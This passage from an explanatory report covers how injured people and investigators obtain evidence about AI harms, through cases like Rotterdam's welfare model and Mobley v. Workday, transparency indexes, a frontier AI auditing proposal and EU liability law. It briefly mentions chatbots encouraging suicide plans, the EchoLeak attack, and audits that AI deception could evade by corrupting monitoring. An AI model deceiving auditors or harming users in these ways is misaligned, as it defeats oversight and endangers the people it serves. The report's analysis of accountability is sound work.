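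OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure meant over a million people a week, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

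OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15 per cent, unless the company corrected for them.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, because it has no comparison group. If 0.10 per cent of similar people who don't use chatbots plan suicide in a given week, ChatGPT's users have 1.5 times their risk, but if 0.30 per cent do, ChatGPT's users have half their risk. Neither result would show whether ChatGPT was the cause, because people who are already in distress may be more or less likely to open a chatbot. The figure also counts what people typed, and many of them may have been planning suicide before they typed anything. Evidence of whether they later came to harm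 is mostly in medical and coroners' records.

A better comparison would use the release of a new model. OpenAI reports that in difficult conversations about self-harm, experts found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If a company gave a safer model to randomly chosen users a month before everyone else, health researchers could count hospital admissions for self-harm in both groups. If the rates were 8 and 10 per 100,000, the difference could easily be chance with 100,000 users in each group. With 10 million in each, the counts would be about 800 and 1,000, strong evidence that the choice of model matters. Somebody would have to link users to their medical records, which raises serious privacy problems, and the experiment would not show whether either model was safer than no chatbot at all.

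The formula's second assumption is especially doubtful here. A chatbot may persuade one person to call a friend and encourage another person's suicide plans. Even if OpenAI proved that ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it causes, Adam Raine's parents could still be right that it caused their son's death. Population data would help show whether ChatGPT can cause suicides and how often, but a court would still need Adam's conversations and evidence about the rest of his life.

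### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In one investigation, reporters obtained both the population data and the model. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model calculated a risk score from 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and case workers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year.

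Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also supplied the list of variables, its evaluations and its handbook for data scientists, and handed over the model file when it faced possible court action.

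The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters inspected the code behind the charts and found rows of the real data, without names, that the city had included by accident. They needed nearly two years to get everything. Feathers (2023) called this "epically, mythically difficult" in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

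Lighthouse Reports compared the scores of real groups in the data. The reporters then made two copies of the data and changed one characteristic for everyone. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored both.

| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | Parents over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | A factor of 1.09 for people with one child |
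| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Parenthood itself therefore explained only a small part of the gap between parents and others, and the gap between men and women understated the effect of gender. The reporters built artificial data to resemble the real data. In it, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged, but changing a person's gender to female still raised the score. An investigator who had only the results for each group might have concluded that the model favoured women.

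Because the reporters had the model, they could also check whether gender had raised a particular person's score. If a welfare recipient's score would have fallen below the threshold had the city recorded her as a man, gender was a but-for cause of her being flagged, and establishing this doesn't require the probability formula. She could not have found this out by herself, because citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to external auditors cited by Rainforest Journalism Fund.

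The reporters did not get the labels recording which people in the training data had broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates for men and women. The labels would have had problems too, because the people in the training data were not representative of recipients. About half had a fraud label, compared with about 21 per cent of a random sample of recipients, because the city had chosen many of them through tips and targeted investigations. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, although age influenced the score more than anything else.

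Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city said it had never run the test. The city suspended the model in 2021 and later acknowledged that the overall findings of bias were valid.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The claimants in the lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, can't run its model and don't have complete data on applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and that they rejected him every time. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024. The judge has rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly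 neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

The claimants have tried to get most of the data that such a claim requires:

| Data sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Group membership of the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data | Workday told the court that "no such data exists" |
| Workday's bias tests | The court held that lawyer-client privilege protects them |
| Employers' data on applicants | The court held that Workday does not control them |
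| Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce and hiring | The court ordered Workday to produce them |

The first result comes from *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), and the others come from an order of May 29, 2026. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's contracts, each employer owns its applicants' data. The claimants can demand the data from employers instead, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the employers they asked told them to get it from Workday.

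In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On September 14, 2026 the claimants asked to bring class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday argues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants obtained do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

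The 15,000 people know their own ages, but their accounts can't replace the missing data. They chose to join a lawsuit about rejection, so their experiences don't show how often older applicants succeed or how younger applicants fare.

Workday also argues that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to treating the claimants' statements as proof of causation, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless. If employers with a feature rejected 99 per cent of older applicants and the others rejected 95 per cent, the claimants would still report many rejections from both groups. An investigator would want to compare rejection rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on, and over the same period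 at employers that never did.

### An applicant whom a fair system would also have rejected

Suppose 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs through a biased system, and 50 get interviews. A fair system would have selected those 50 and 30 others. The bias therefore deprived older applicants of 30 of the 80 interviews they should have had, which is a serious harm. But 920 of the 950 rejected people would have been rejected anyway. The relative risk (RR) of rejection is 950 ÷ 920, or about 1.03, and the probability that bias caused a given rejection is about 3 per cent.

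For an applicant among the 920, the bias was not a but-for cause of the rejection, but she may still have suffered a different harm. When the court provisionally allowed the age group in *Mobley*, it described the common injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). On that view, the applicants could join together despite their different qualifications. If the system lowered her score because of her age, the bias was a but-for cause of the lower score, even though she would not have got the interview either way.

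Because of this distinction, she has good reason to demand a fair assessment and a change to the system, but a weak claim to the salary she would have earned. An investigator could find out whether she is one of the 30 or one of the 920 by removing the clues to her age and scoring her application again, much as the reporters did in Rotterdam. The investigator would also need to know what score the employer required for an interview and whether its recruiters ever made exceptions.

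## What developers withhold, and whether their reasons hold

Only Workday and its customers could remove the clues to an applicant's age and score her application again. She would have to ask them, and they might refuse. AI companies decide for themselves how much information to make public, and most publish very little about their training data or what happens once people use their models.

### How much companies publish

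*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the latest edition of the index. It scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Developers earn a point for each yes on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The questions cover what went into the model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use afterwards (36). Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

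The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Scores also varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and contents of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
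| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks, and tests for them | 32% |
| Release, including change logs | 69% |
| Rules for acceptable use | 69% |

A company earns a point for publishing something on a subject, whether or not it would be enough for an investigator. All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, including OpenAI, which admitted that same year that its release notes for GPT-4o had contained too little information. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM released the code and prompts for its tests of risks.

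The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall of 17 points exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, altered another 36 and kept only 9. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The mix of companies changed too, with nine appearing in both editions. Judging by the published scores, the average for those nine fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5.

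Better evidence that disclosure has declined comes from facts that companies once disclosed but no longer do. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Companies have also become less willing to submit reports to researchers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of those approached in 2024 agreed to do so, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

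Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold information an auditor needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Long technical reports may also leave out important details. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 has useful information about the model's abilities, limitations and safety work, but doesn't explain how OpenAI built the dataset or trained the model.

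### Agents, and systems that have already caused concern

Developers publish even less about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. Eight of those facts concerned safety, making 240 safety entries in total, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety.

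Developers often publish tests of the underlying model rather than of the agent built on it. Only four of the 30 agents had safety documents of their own. This gap is serious because harms like the EchoLeak attack depend on the tools and filters around a model. Users also have uneven access to records of what their own agents did. Ten agents provided a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning, while twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

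The 2024 study of data transparency by Worth and colleagues started from incidents instead of companies. The researchers took 135 incident reports from January 2022 to March 2024 that mentioned data. They excluded 23 that didn't identify the system clearly enough, and others for reasons such as duplication, which left 54 systems. They couldn't identify the model in 29 of these, including driving software, facial recognition and recommendation systems. The other 25 met an average of two of the ten indicators for data, and nine of those 25 met none.

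One researcher did the sampling and scoring, and nobody asked the companies to correct the results, so the study probably missed some information. But it shows how one missing fact can stop an inquiry. An investigator who can't find out which model a product uses can't look up that model's training data, however well its developer has documented them.

### Withheld, deleted or never recorded

An empty entry in one of these indexes may mean that a company is keeping a record private, or that it has no record. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they can find no public information and "none" only when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist. The transparency index gives a company a point for measuring and disclosing the overlap between its training data and its test questions. No company earned that point, but the score doesn't show whether any of them had measured the overlap.

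Sometimes a developer doesn't have the information because another company holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told the index's researchers that they lacked data from deployers about how people use their models. The researchers now award a point to a developer that admits such a gap and names the company it depends on, so an investigator at least knows whom to ask next.

This table shows roughly who gets each kind of record, based on these surveys and the cases in earlier sections, though this varies by company.

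| Record | Usually published | Sometimes shown to selected auditors | Usually produced only under compulsion | Sometimes not kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Nothing, though users can see their own chats | Sets of transcripts | The full log of a harmful use | Expired logs, and those under zero-retention agreements |
| Version records and change logs | Dates and summaries of the main changes | Several versions to test | Exact prompts, settings and server routing | Small changes that nobody logged |
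| Build records | An outline | Very little | Training data, instructions to raters, rewards | Why staff included a source |
| Test results | Overall scores | Methods and internal reports | Results for each test case | Tests that nobody ran |
| Complaints and warnings | A few, after publicity | Very little | Complaint files and alerts | What staff did about a complaint |
| Design and release documents | Rules for the model's behaviour | Risk assessments | Approvals, objections and contracts | Decisions made in conversation |
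| Data about other people | Totals | Very little | Outcomes for each person | Sex, race or age, if nobody asked |

A court order can help with the fourth column but not the last, because a judge can't order an organisation to hand over the results of a test it never ran, such as Rotterdam's test for over-represented groups. Somebody could still run the test if the model and suitable data survive.

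When a company refuses a request for a record, investigators should ask whether the record exists and, if not, whether it ever did and when the company deleted it. The answers can themselves be evidence. If a bank deleted its logs the day after a complaint, it needs to explain the timing. If it never kept any, the investigator can move on to the credit bureau's records.

### Trade secrets

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's answer was that the information was proprietary and that it withheld it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google's reasons were more specific. It declined to publish how much computation it had used in training, for these reasons:

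1. The amount of computation and the number of parameters (the model's weights), together with its architecture and a summary of its training data, could reveal Google's methods to competitors.
2. The same combination could help malicious people to work out further details and find security weaknesses.
3. These risks outweigh the benefit of publishing the figures.

The first premise is plausible, because developers compete on these choices. But IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, including its cost and the computation used, and it advertises its Granite models as trustworthy enough for businesses. So a company can publish all this and stay in the market. Google might have more to lose, because competitors might learn more valuable secrets from a model that cost much more than the roughly $10 million IBM reported for Granite 3 8B.

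The third premise is the weakest once someone has been hurt. Google was weighing the benefits of publishing to everyone, but an investigator needs only private access to the records that bear on one harm. The benefit is also greater, because the findings may determine who has to pay for the harm and whether it will happen again.

Trade secrecy is therefore a strong reason to withhold weights, training recipes or the exact mixture of data, but a weak reason to withhold a complaint, the date of an update or one person's log. In the electrician's case, the most important contents of the log are the bank's old policy and another woman's default, neither of which would reveal how the developer trained the model. Secrets about a withdrawn model also tend to lose value, although its successor may use the same recipe.

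### Users' privacy

Rotterdam cited privacy when it refused to release the training data for its welfare-fraud model. The argument is that a company should refuse on behalf of the people in the data, who never agreed to let an outsider read it, may be identifiable even without their names, and would suffer if it leaked, even though they have nothing to do with the dispute.

Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over thousands of strangers' conversations with a chatbot, some of which will be about suicide. It is a much weaker reason when people ask for their own records. The electrician would hardly invade anyone's privacy by reading the log of her own application, as long as the bank removed the other woman's details.

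Suzanne Adams's estate is in a harder position, because it wants the chats of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who is dead and can't consent, and OpenAI has reportedly cited a confidentiality agreement. But Soelberg published some of the chats himself, and his privacy could justify limiting who reads the rest without justifying withholding them from everyone.

Privacy is also a poor reason to withhold totals for large groups. The reporters in Rotterdam needed rows of data, but not names. Worth and colleagues warn against letting vague appeals to "privacy concerns" defeat requests when a company could reduce the risk. People may also need more disclosure to protect their own privacy. Wan and colleagues found that privacy policies from Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain whether and how the companies remove a person's data from their training collections when that person asks for deletion.

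### Security and misuse

Google also argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data. If attackers know which websites a developer collects data from, they can plant harmful examples there, and the next model may learn from them. Developers make a similar argument about tests for dangerous abilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some already withhold details of how a model might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because publishing those details could help people get around the safeguards.

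These arguments are convincing for an unrepaired flaw, the exact rules of a filter or a set of dangerous test questions. They weaken once the company repairs the flaw. A list of training sources may stay sensitive longer, since the next model could use the same websites, but an attacker can no longer poison a model whose training is over.

Security doesn't justify hiding the fact that an incident happened. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the Medicare breach in August without publishing the method, and its silence left the flaw unrepaired.

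Companies can also describe security measures without weakening them much. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which both gave security as a reason for withholding other information.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

Companies seldom say that they are withholding a record because it might help someone sue them. But Wan and colleagues think fear of lawsuits partly explains why only 4 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' risks at release, while 12 published tests of abilities, which attract customers when the results are good. They also think that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data.

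A company that publishes a weakness in its system gives claimants evidence to use against it, while a competitor that never looked for the weakness has nothing to publish. Disclosure therefore leaves the more honest company worse off, so it keeps quiet. These incentives are real, but they give an injured person no reason to accept a refusal. The more clearly a document shows that a company knew of a danger, the more the company stands to lose by producing it, so accepting legal exposure as a reason to withhold documents would give the most important evidence the strongest protection.

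A better version of the argument is that punishing companies for honesty hurts everyone, because they will then test less and write less down. This supports limiting how others can use some disclosures, as the ban on using US accident reports in damages suits does. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "safe harbors", legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, but warns that they must not create a gap in liability. Neither protection justifies hiding test results from everyone.

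Legal privilege protects communications between lawyers and their clients, even when they would help the other side, because people need to speak frankly to their lawyers to get good advice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, privilege kept the company's bias tests from the claimants. The need for frankness is a strong reason to protect a lawyer's advice, but it does little to justify keeping everyone outside Workday from ever learning how its software treats older applicants. An independent expert could run a new test without seeing the lawyers' work, but the claimants in *Mobley* also lack the data for one.

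### Cost

Gathering records takes staff away from other work, and the records may be scattered across many teams. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its staff were too busy to prepare a report. The researchers allowed four weeks for this, and sometimes two more. Google explained some of its refusals by saying that the industry has no standard way to measure environmental effects and that some effects of its models are complicated to measure.

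Searching everything can be very expensive for a company, as OpenAI's review after the Medicare breach shows. Rebuilding an old version of a system may also be expensive if nobody kept its parts together.

But many requests are much smaller. A user who supplies a conversation's identifier is asking for one log, and a list of the tests run before a release should already exist. Cost also depends on how a company keeps its records. If it saves the version number with every answer, it can find the right version in minutes. A company that kept poor records shouldn't be able to use them as a reason to avoid a request. Cost is a good reason to narrow a request or start with a sample, but seldom a good reason to refuse it completely.

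### Ways to show a record without publishing it

Most of these reasons are about who else might see a record. If only a few trustworthy people can see it, they lose much of their force. There are four common methods:

| Method | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction, which hides part of a document | A log that includes another customer's details | The company may hide something relevant |
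| A protective order, in which a court limits who may see evidence and how they may use it | Chats, complaints and internal emails in a lawsuit | Other injured people may never learn what the evidence showed |
| A secure room, where outsiders examine material they can't take away | Weights, code and training data | The company may watch the work or control the tools |
| An independent expert, who examines the material and reports an answer | A narrow technical question | Everyone has to trust the expert |

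Someone outside the company should check the redactions. Soelberg chose which chats to publish, and each side in the Raine case has in effect accused the other of reading the record selectively. A judge or neutral expert could compare the redacted copy with the original to make sure the company has removed private details, such as a stranger's name, and not embarrassing replies from its chatbot.

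A protective order covers far more material, but it requires a lawsuit and can leave the public with a settlement and no explanation. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to publish a short statement of the cause. A statement that "the filter did not run on June 10" would warn other customers without revealing how the filter works.

Companies already use secure rooms in mergers, where a "clean team" may study a competitor's confidential figures before the sale while staying out of decisions in which they could misuse them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the company's offices or on laptops it monitors. The company should also be unable to watch or influence the auditors' tests, because if it knows the questions, it can train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried doing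 part of this with software that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

An independent expert might be enough for the electrician. The expert could read the full log at the bank and answer three questions:

1. Did the text that the model read on June 10 include the old lending policy?
2. Did it include a default belonging to someone else?
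3. When the system runs the application again with both corrected, does it recommend approval?

The answers would explain why she was refused without revealing the developer's prompts or the other woman's name. But the expert must be free to ask a fourth question, because if the system still recommended refusal with both faults corrected, the first three answers would not help her find the cause.

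### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes regular audits that combine several of these methods. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, and the other authors come from universities, research groups and auditing bodies. They argue that publishing more information can't create enough trust by itself, because some details should stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors read companies' private accounts and publish a conclusion, and the authors want something similar for the safety and security of the most capable AI systems.

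Their four levels of assurance differ in what auditors would see and what they could still miss:

| Level | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Several versions of a system, with reasoning traces and with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and statements from the company | Systems the company didn't mention, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
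| Moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, and anything else they ask for | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of chips and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

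The paper called the cost estimates very uncertain. It recommended the limited level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It said that auditors could already do limited audits and might be able to do moderate ones by mid-2026, but that the two higher levels would need more research.

The plan has several safeguards against a company choosing what auditors see. Auditors would compare public documents with private ones, sample logs at random and give employees a protected way to report problems. The auditors would also disclose their financial ties to the company, and at the high level someone else would have to pay them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about what it withheld. This last rule would be particularly useful because a company could otherwise gain by refusing.

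Audit reports would also list the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and those conclusions would expire when the system changed in an important way. That would have helped with GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept updating after its launch.

### What an injured person would get from an audit

Regular audits might prevent harm. If they didn't, an auditor who had already repeated the developer's tests could later help an injured person by confirming what those tests had found. The risks in the plan include a model's unintended behaviour, emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm, so it covers the subject of the Raine case. Preparing material for an outsider can also reveal problems, as Anthropic found when it gathered transcripts for METR.

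But the plan is for people who have to decide whether to trust a company, such as customers, investors, insurers and governments. An injured person needs an explanation of one event, and several features of the plan make it a poor source of one:

- **It covers developers only.** In the electrician's case, auditors would examine the company that trained the model, but not the bank, which left the old policy in its retrieval store.
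- **It concentrates on serious harm.** The authors checked their list of risks against 300 recent incidents and found that it covered all of them except those without frontier AI and those that did no very significant harm. One wrongly refused loan might count as too small.
- **Auditors mostly look at samples.** Even a moderate audit would be unlikely to include the log of one particular conversation.
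- **Companies may fix problems before the results come out.** This is good for future users, but a person harmed earlier needs to know about the fault as it was.
- **She would probably see only a summary.** Full reports would go to the company's directors and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else might get a shortened or redacted version.

The cheapest audit would also cost 20 to 40 times as much as the $15,000 loan she applied for. She couldn't pay for one, but she wouldn't need to if an auditor already had access to the system. The auditor could answer questions like the electrician's three at little extra cost. The developer or an insurer could pay, and the auditor could charge complainants a small fee, refundable if the complaint was justified, to discourage frivolous questions. The plan would need a rule giving injured people the right to ask, and someone would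 have to audit deployers too.

### What developers have accepted

In December 2025 practice was still far from this plan. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen reasoning traces and internal documents, and the British and American institutes had found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts that review among the first audits at the limited level. Outsiders had also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems.

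These examples weaken the claim that developers can't safely show private material to outsiders, since developers have already done so. OpenAI and Anthropic even gave access to a direct competitor. But developers gave all this access voluntarily, generally under confidential contracts, and they could strongly influence what the evaluators examined, when they examined it and what they published.

Most of this work was about what a model might do in the future. Companies have been more willing to show outsiders their records of a past harm when they needed to defend themselves or when a regulator was already investigating. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's transcripts in its own defense, and Uber shared records with investigators after the crash in Tempe. Only 5 of the 13 companies in the transparency index name the outsiders they hire to assess risks, so injured people may not know whom to ask for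 an independent account.

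## Legal rights to the information

An injured person in Europe, a person refused a loan, a regulator and an American claimant have different rights to a company's records. Much of this law is so new that courts have barely used it, and some does not apply yet.

### Injured people in the European Union

Since the 1980s, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules, counts software as a product and gives injured people a right to evidence.

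It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (the original text had December 9, but the EU corrected the date in May). Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules. It's unclear which rules apply to a chatbot that has been available for years but regularly gets a new model. A "substantial modification" restarts the ten-year limit on claims, but the articles don't specify whether it also brings an old product under the new rules.

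The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. The electrician could not use it because a refused loan is none of these.

Here is an invented claim that would qualify. In February 2027 a man in Hamburg subscribes to a new health app, photographs a box of heart pills and asks how many to take. The app gives ten times the right dose, and he spends nine days in hospital. A small company sells the app, which runs on an American developer's model. The claim would go through these steps:

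1. **He sues.** The new right to evidence exists only once there is a case before a national court, though some countries have their own rules for getting evidence earlier.
2. **He shows that his claim is plausible.** He needs enough facts and evidence to support "the plausibility of the claim", which is less than proof. A screenshot, the pill box and his hospital notes should be enough.
3. **The court orders disclosure.** The company must produce relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make it present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
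4. **The court deals with trade secrets.** It has to weigh the company's interest in confidentiality, and that of any third party. It can order disclosure and still protect the secret, for example by limiting who may read the document.
5. **He proves his case.** He has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court can presume some of this:

| What has to be established | What the court presumes |
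|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

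A tenfold dose is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the man from Hamburg might not need the company's evidence. But suppose the company replies that his photo was blurred and that any app might have misread it. The court orders the company to produce the photo as the model received it, the version record for that day and the results of its tests on blurred labels. The company produces the photo and the version record but refuses to produce the test results, so the court presumes that the app was defective.

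If the court treats a presumed defect as established, it can also presume that the defect caused the overdose, because an overdose is the kind of injury that a dosing error typically causes. The text is not explicit about whether a presumed defect counts as established.

The company can still rebut both presumptions. It might show that a pharmacist had already told him the same wrong dose and that he never relied on the app. It can't avoid liability by proving that an update introduced the fault after launch if it controlled the updates. In most countries it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If he ignored a clear warning, the court may reduce his compensation.

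### What the presumptions leave out

The man from Hamburg can win his case on a presumption without learning why the app got the dose wrong. If the missing test results show that the company knew about the fault, and thousands of other people have used the app, the company might prefer to lose his case rather than produce the results. The presumption is still much better than nothing for an injured person, but it is a poor substitute for the test results when an investigator wants to prevent the next overdose.

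The right also covers only evidence that the defendant has. The man has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the log has expired by the time he sues, the defendant could argue that it has not "failed to disclose" anything because it no longer has the log. He would then have to rely on the rule in the last row of the table and show that a defect was likely.

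The app company may never have had the developer's training records either. He would need to sue the developer too to get them. He can do this if the developer's model was a defective component of the app, because the Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product.

### Which countries have adopted the new rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania were the only three of the 27 member states that had finished. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

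Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted on the bill on October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and approved it (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria is late, because five days before the deadline its government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

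Until a country writes an EU directive into national law, one private party generally can't enforce it against another, so a delay can hurt claimants. Someone injured in Vienna in January might have to rely on the old Austrian law, under which a company risks much less by refusing to disclose.

The national laws will also differ. The drafts in Finland and Sweden drop "excessive" from "excessive difficulties". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) expects this to make the last presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows the omission and thinks courts may have to decide. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new disclosure rules go beyond existing Belgian law.

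Reed Smith also warns companies that many member states don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. Unlike Workday, a European company that asked its own legal department to test for bias might therefore have to produce the results.

The Directive does not cover people with other kinds of loss, such as rejected job applicants. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people sue over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing it back.

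### People refused by an automated decision

The electrician's best route in Europe would be data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They should normally receive it within a month, without going to court. If a computer made an important decision about them by itself, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

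In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated credit decisions, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people can't understand one. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

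The Court also ruled that if a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't make trade secrets a general reason to refuse such requests. The company therefore can't decide its own claim of secrecy, which may be the most useful part of the ruling for investigators.

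Suppose the electrician had applied to a bank in Vienna. A copy of her data should reveal another woman's default, because the bank holds it as information about the electrician. But an explanation based on changing her data could easily mislead her. Either fault was enough for a refusal, so if the bank changed only the default, or only her time in the job, the result would still be a refusal, and the bank could honestly tell her that neither fact made any difference. The bank would have to change both at once to explain the refusal properly.

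She is probably not entitled to a copy of the old policy, because it isn't personal data. The bank should still tell her about the policy's two-year rule, since it was one of the principles the bank actually applied. The bank can only do this if it knows that the model read the old page, so it needs the activity log even if she never sees it.

The right to an explanation clearly covers only decisions that were solely automated. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose officers seriously consider each application could still argue that the right doesn't apply.

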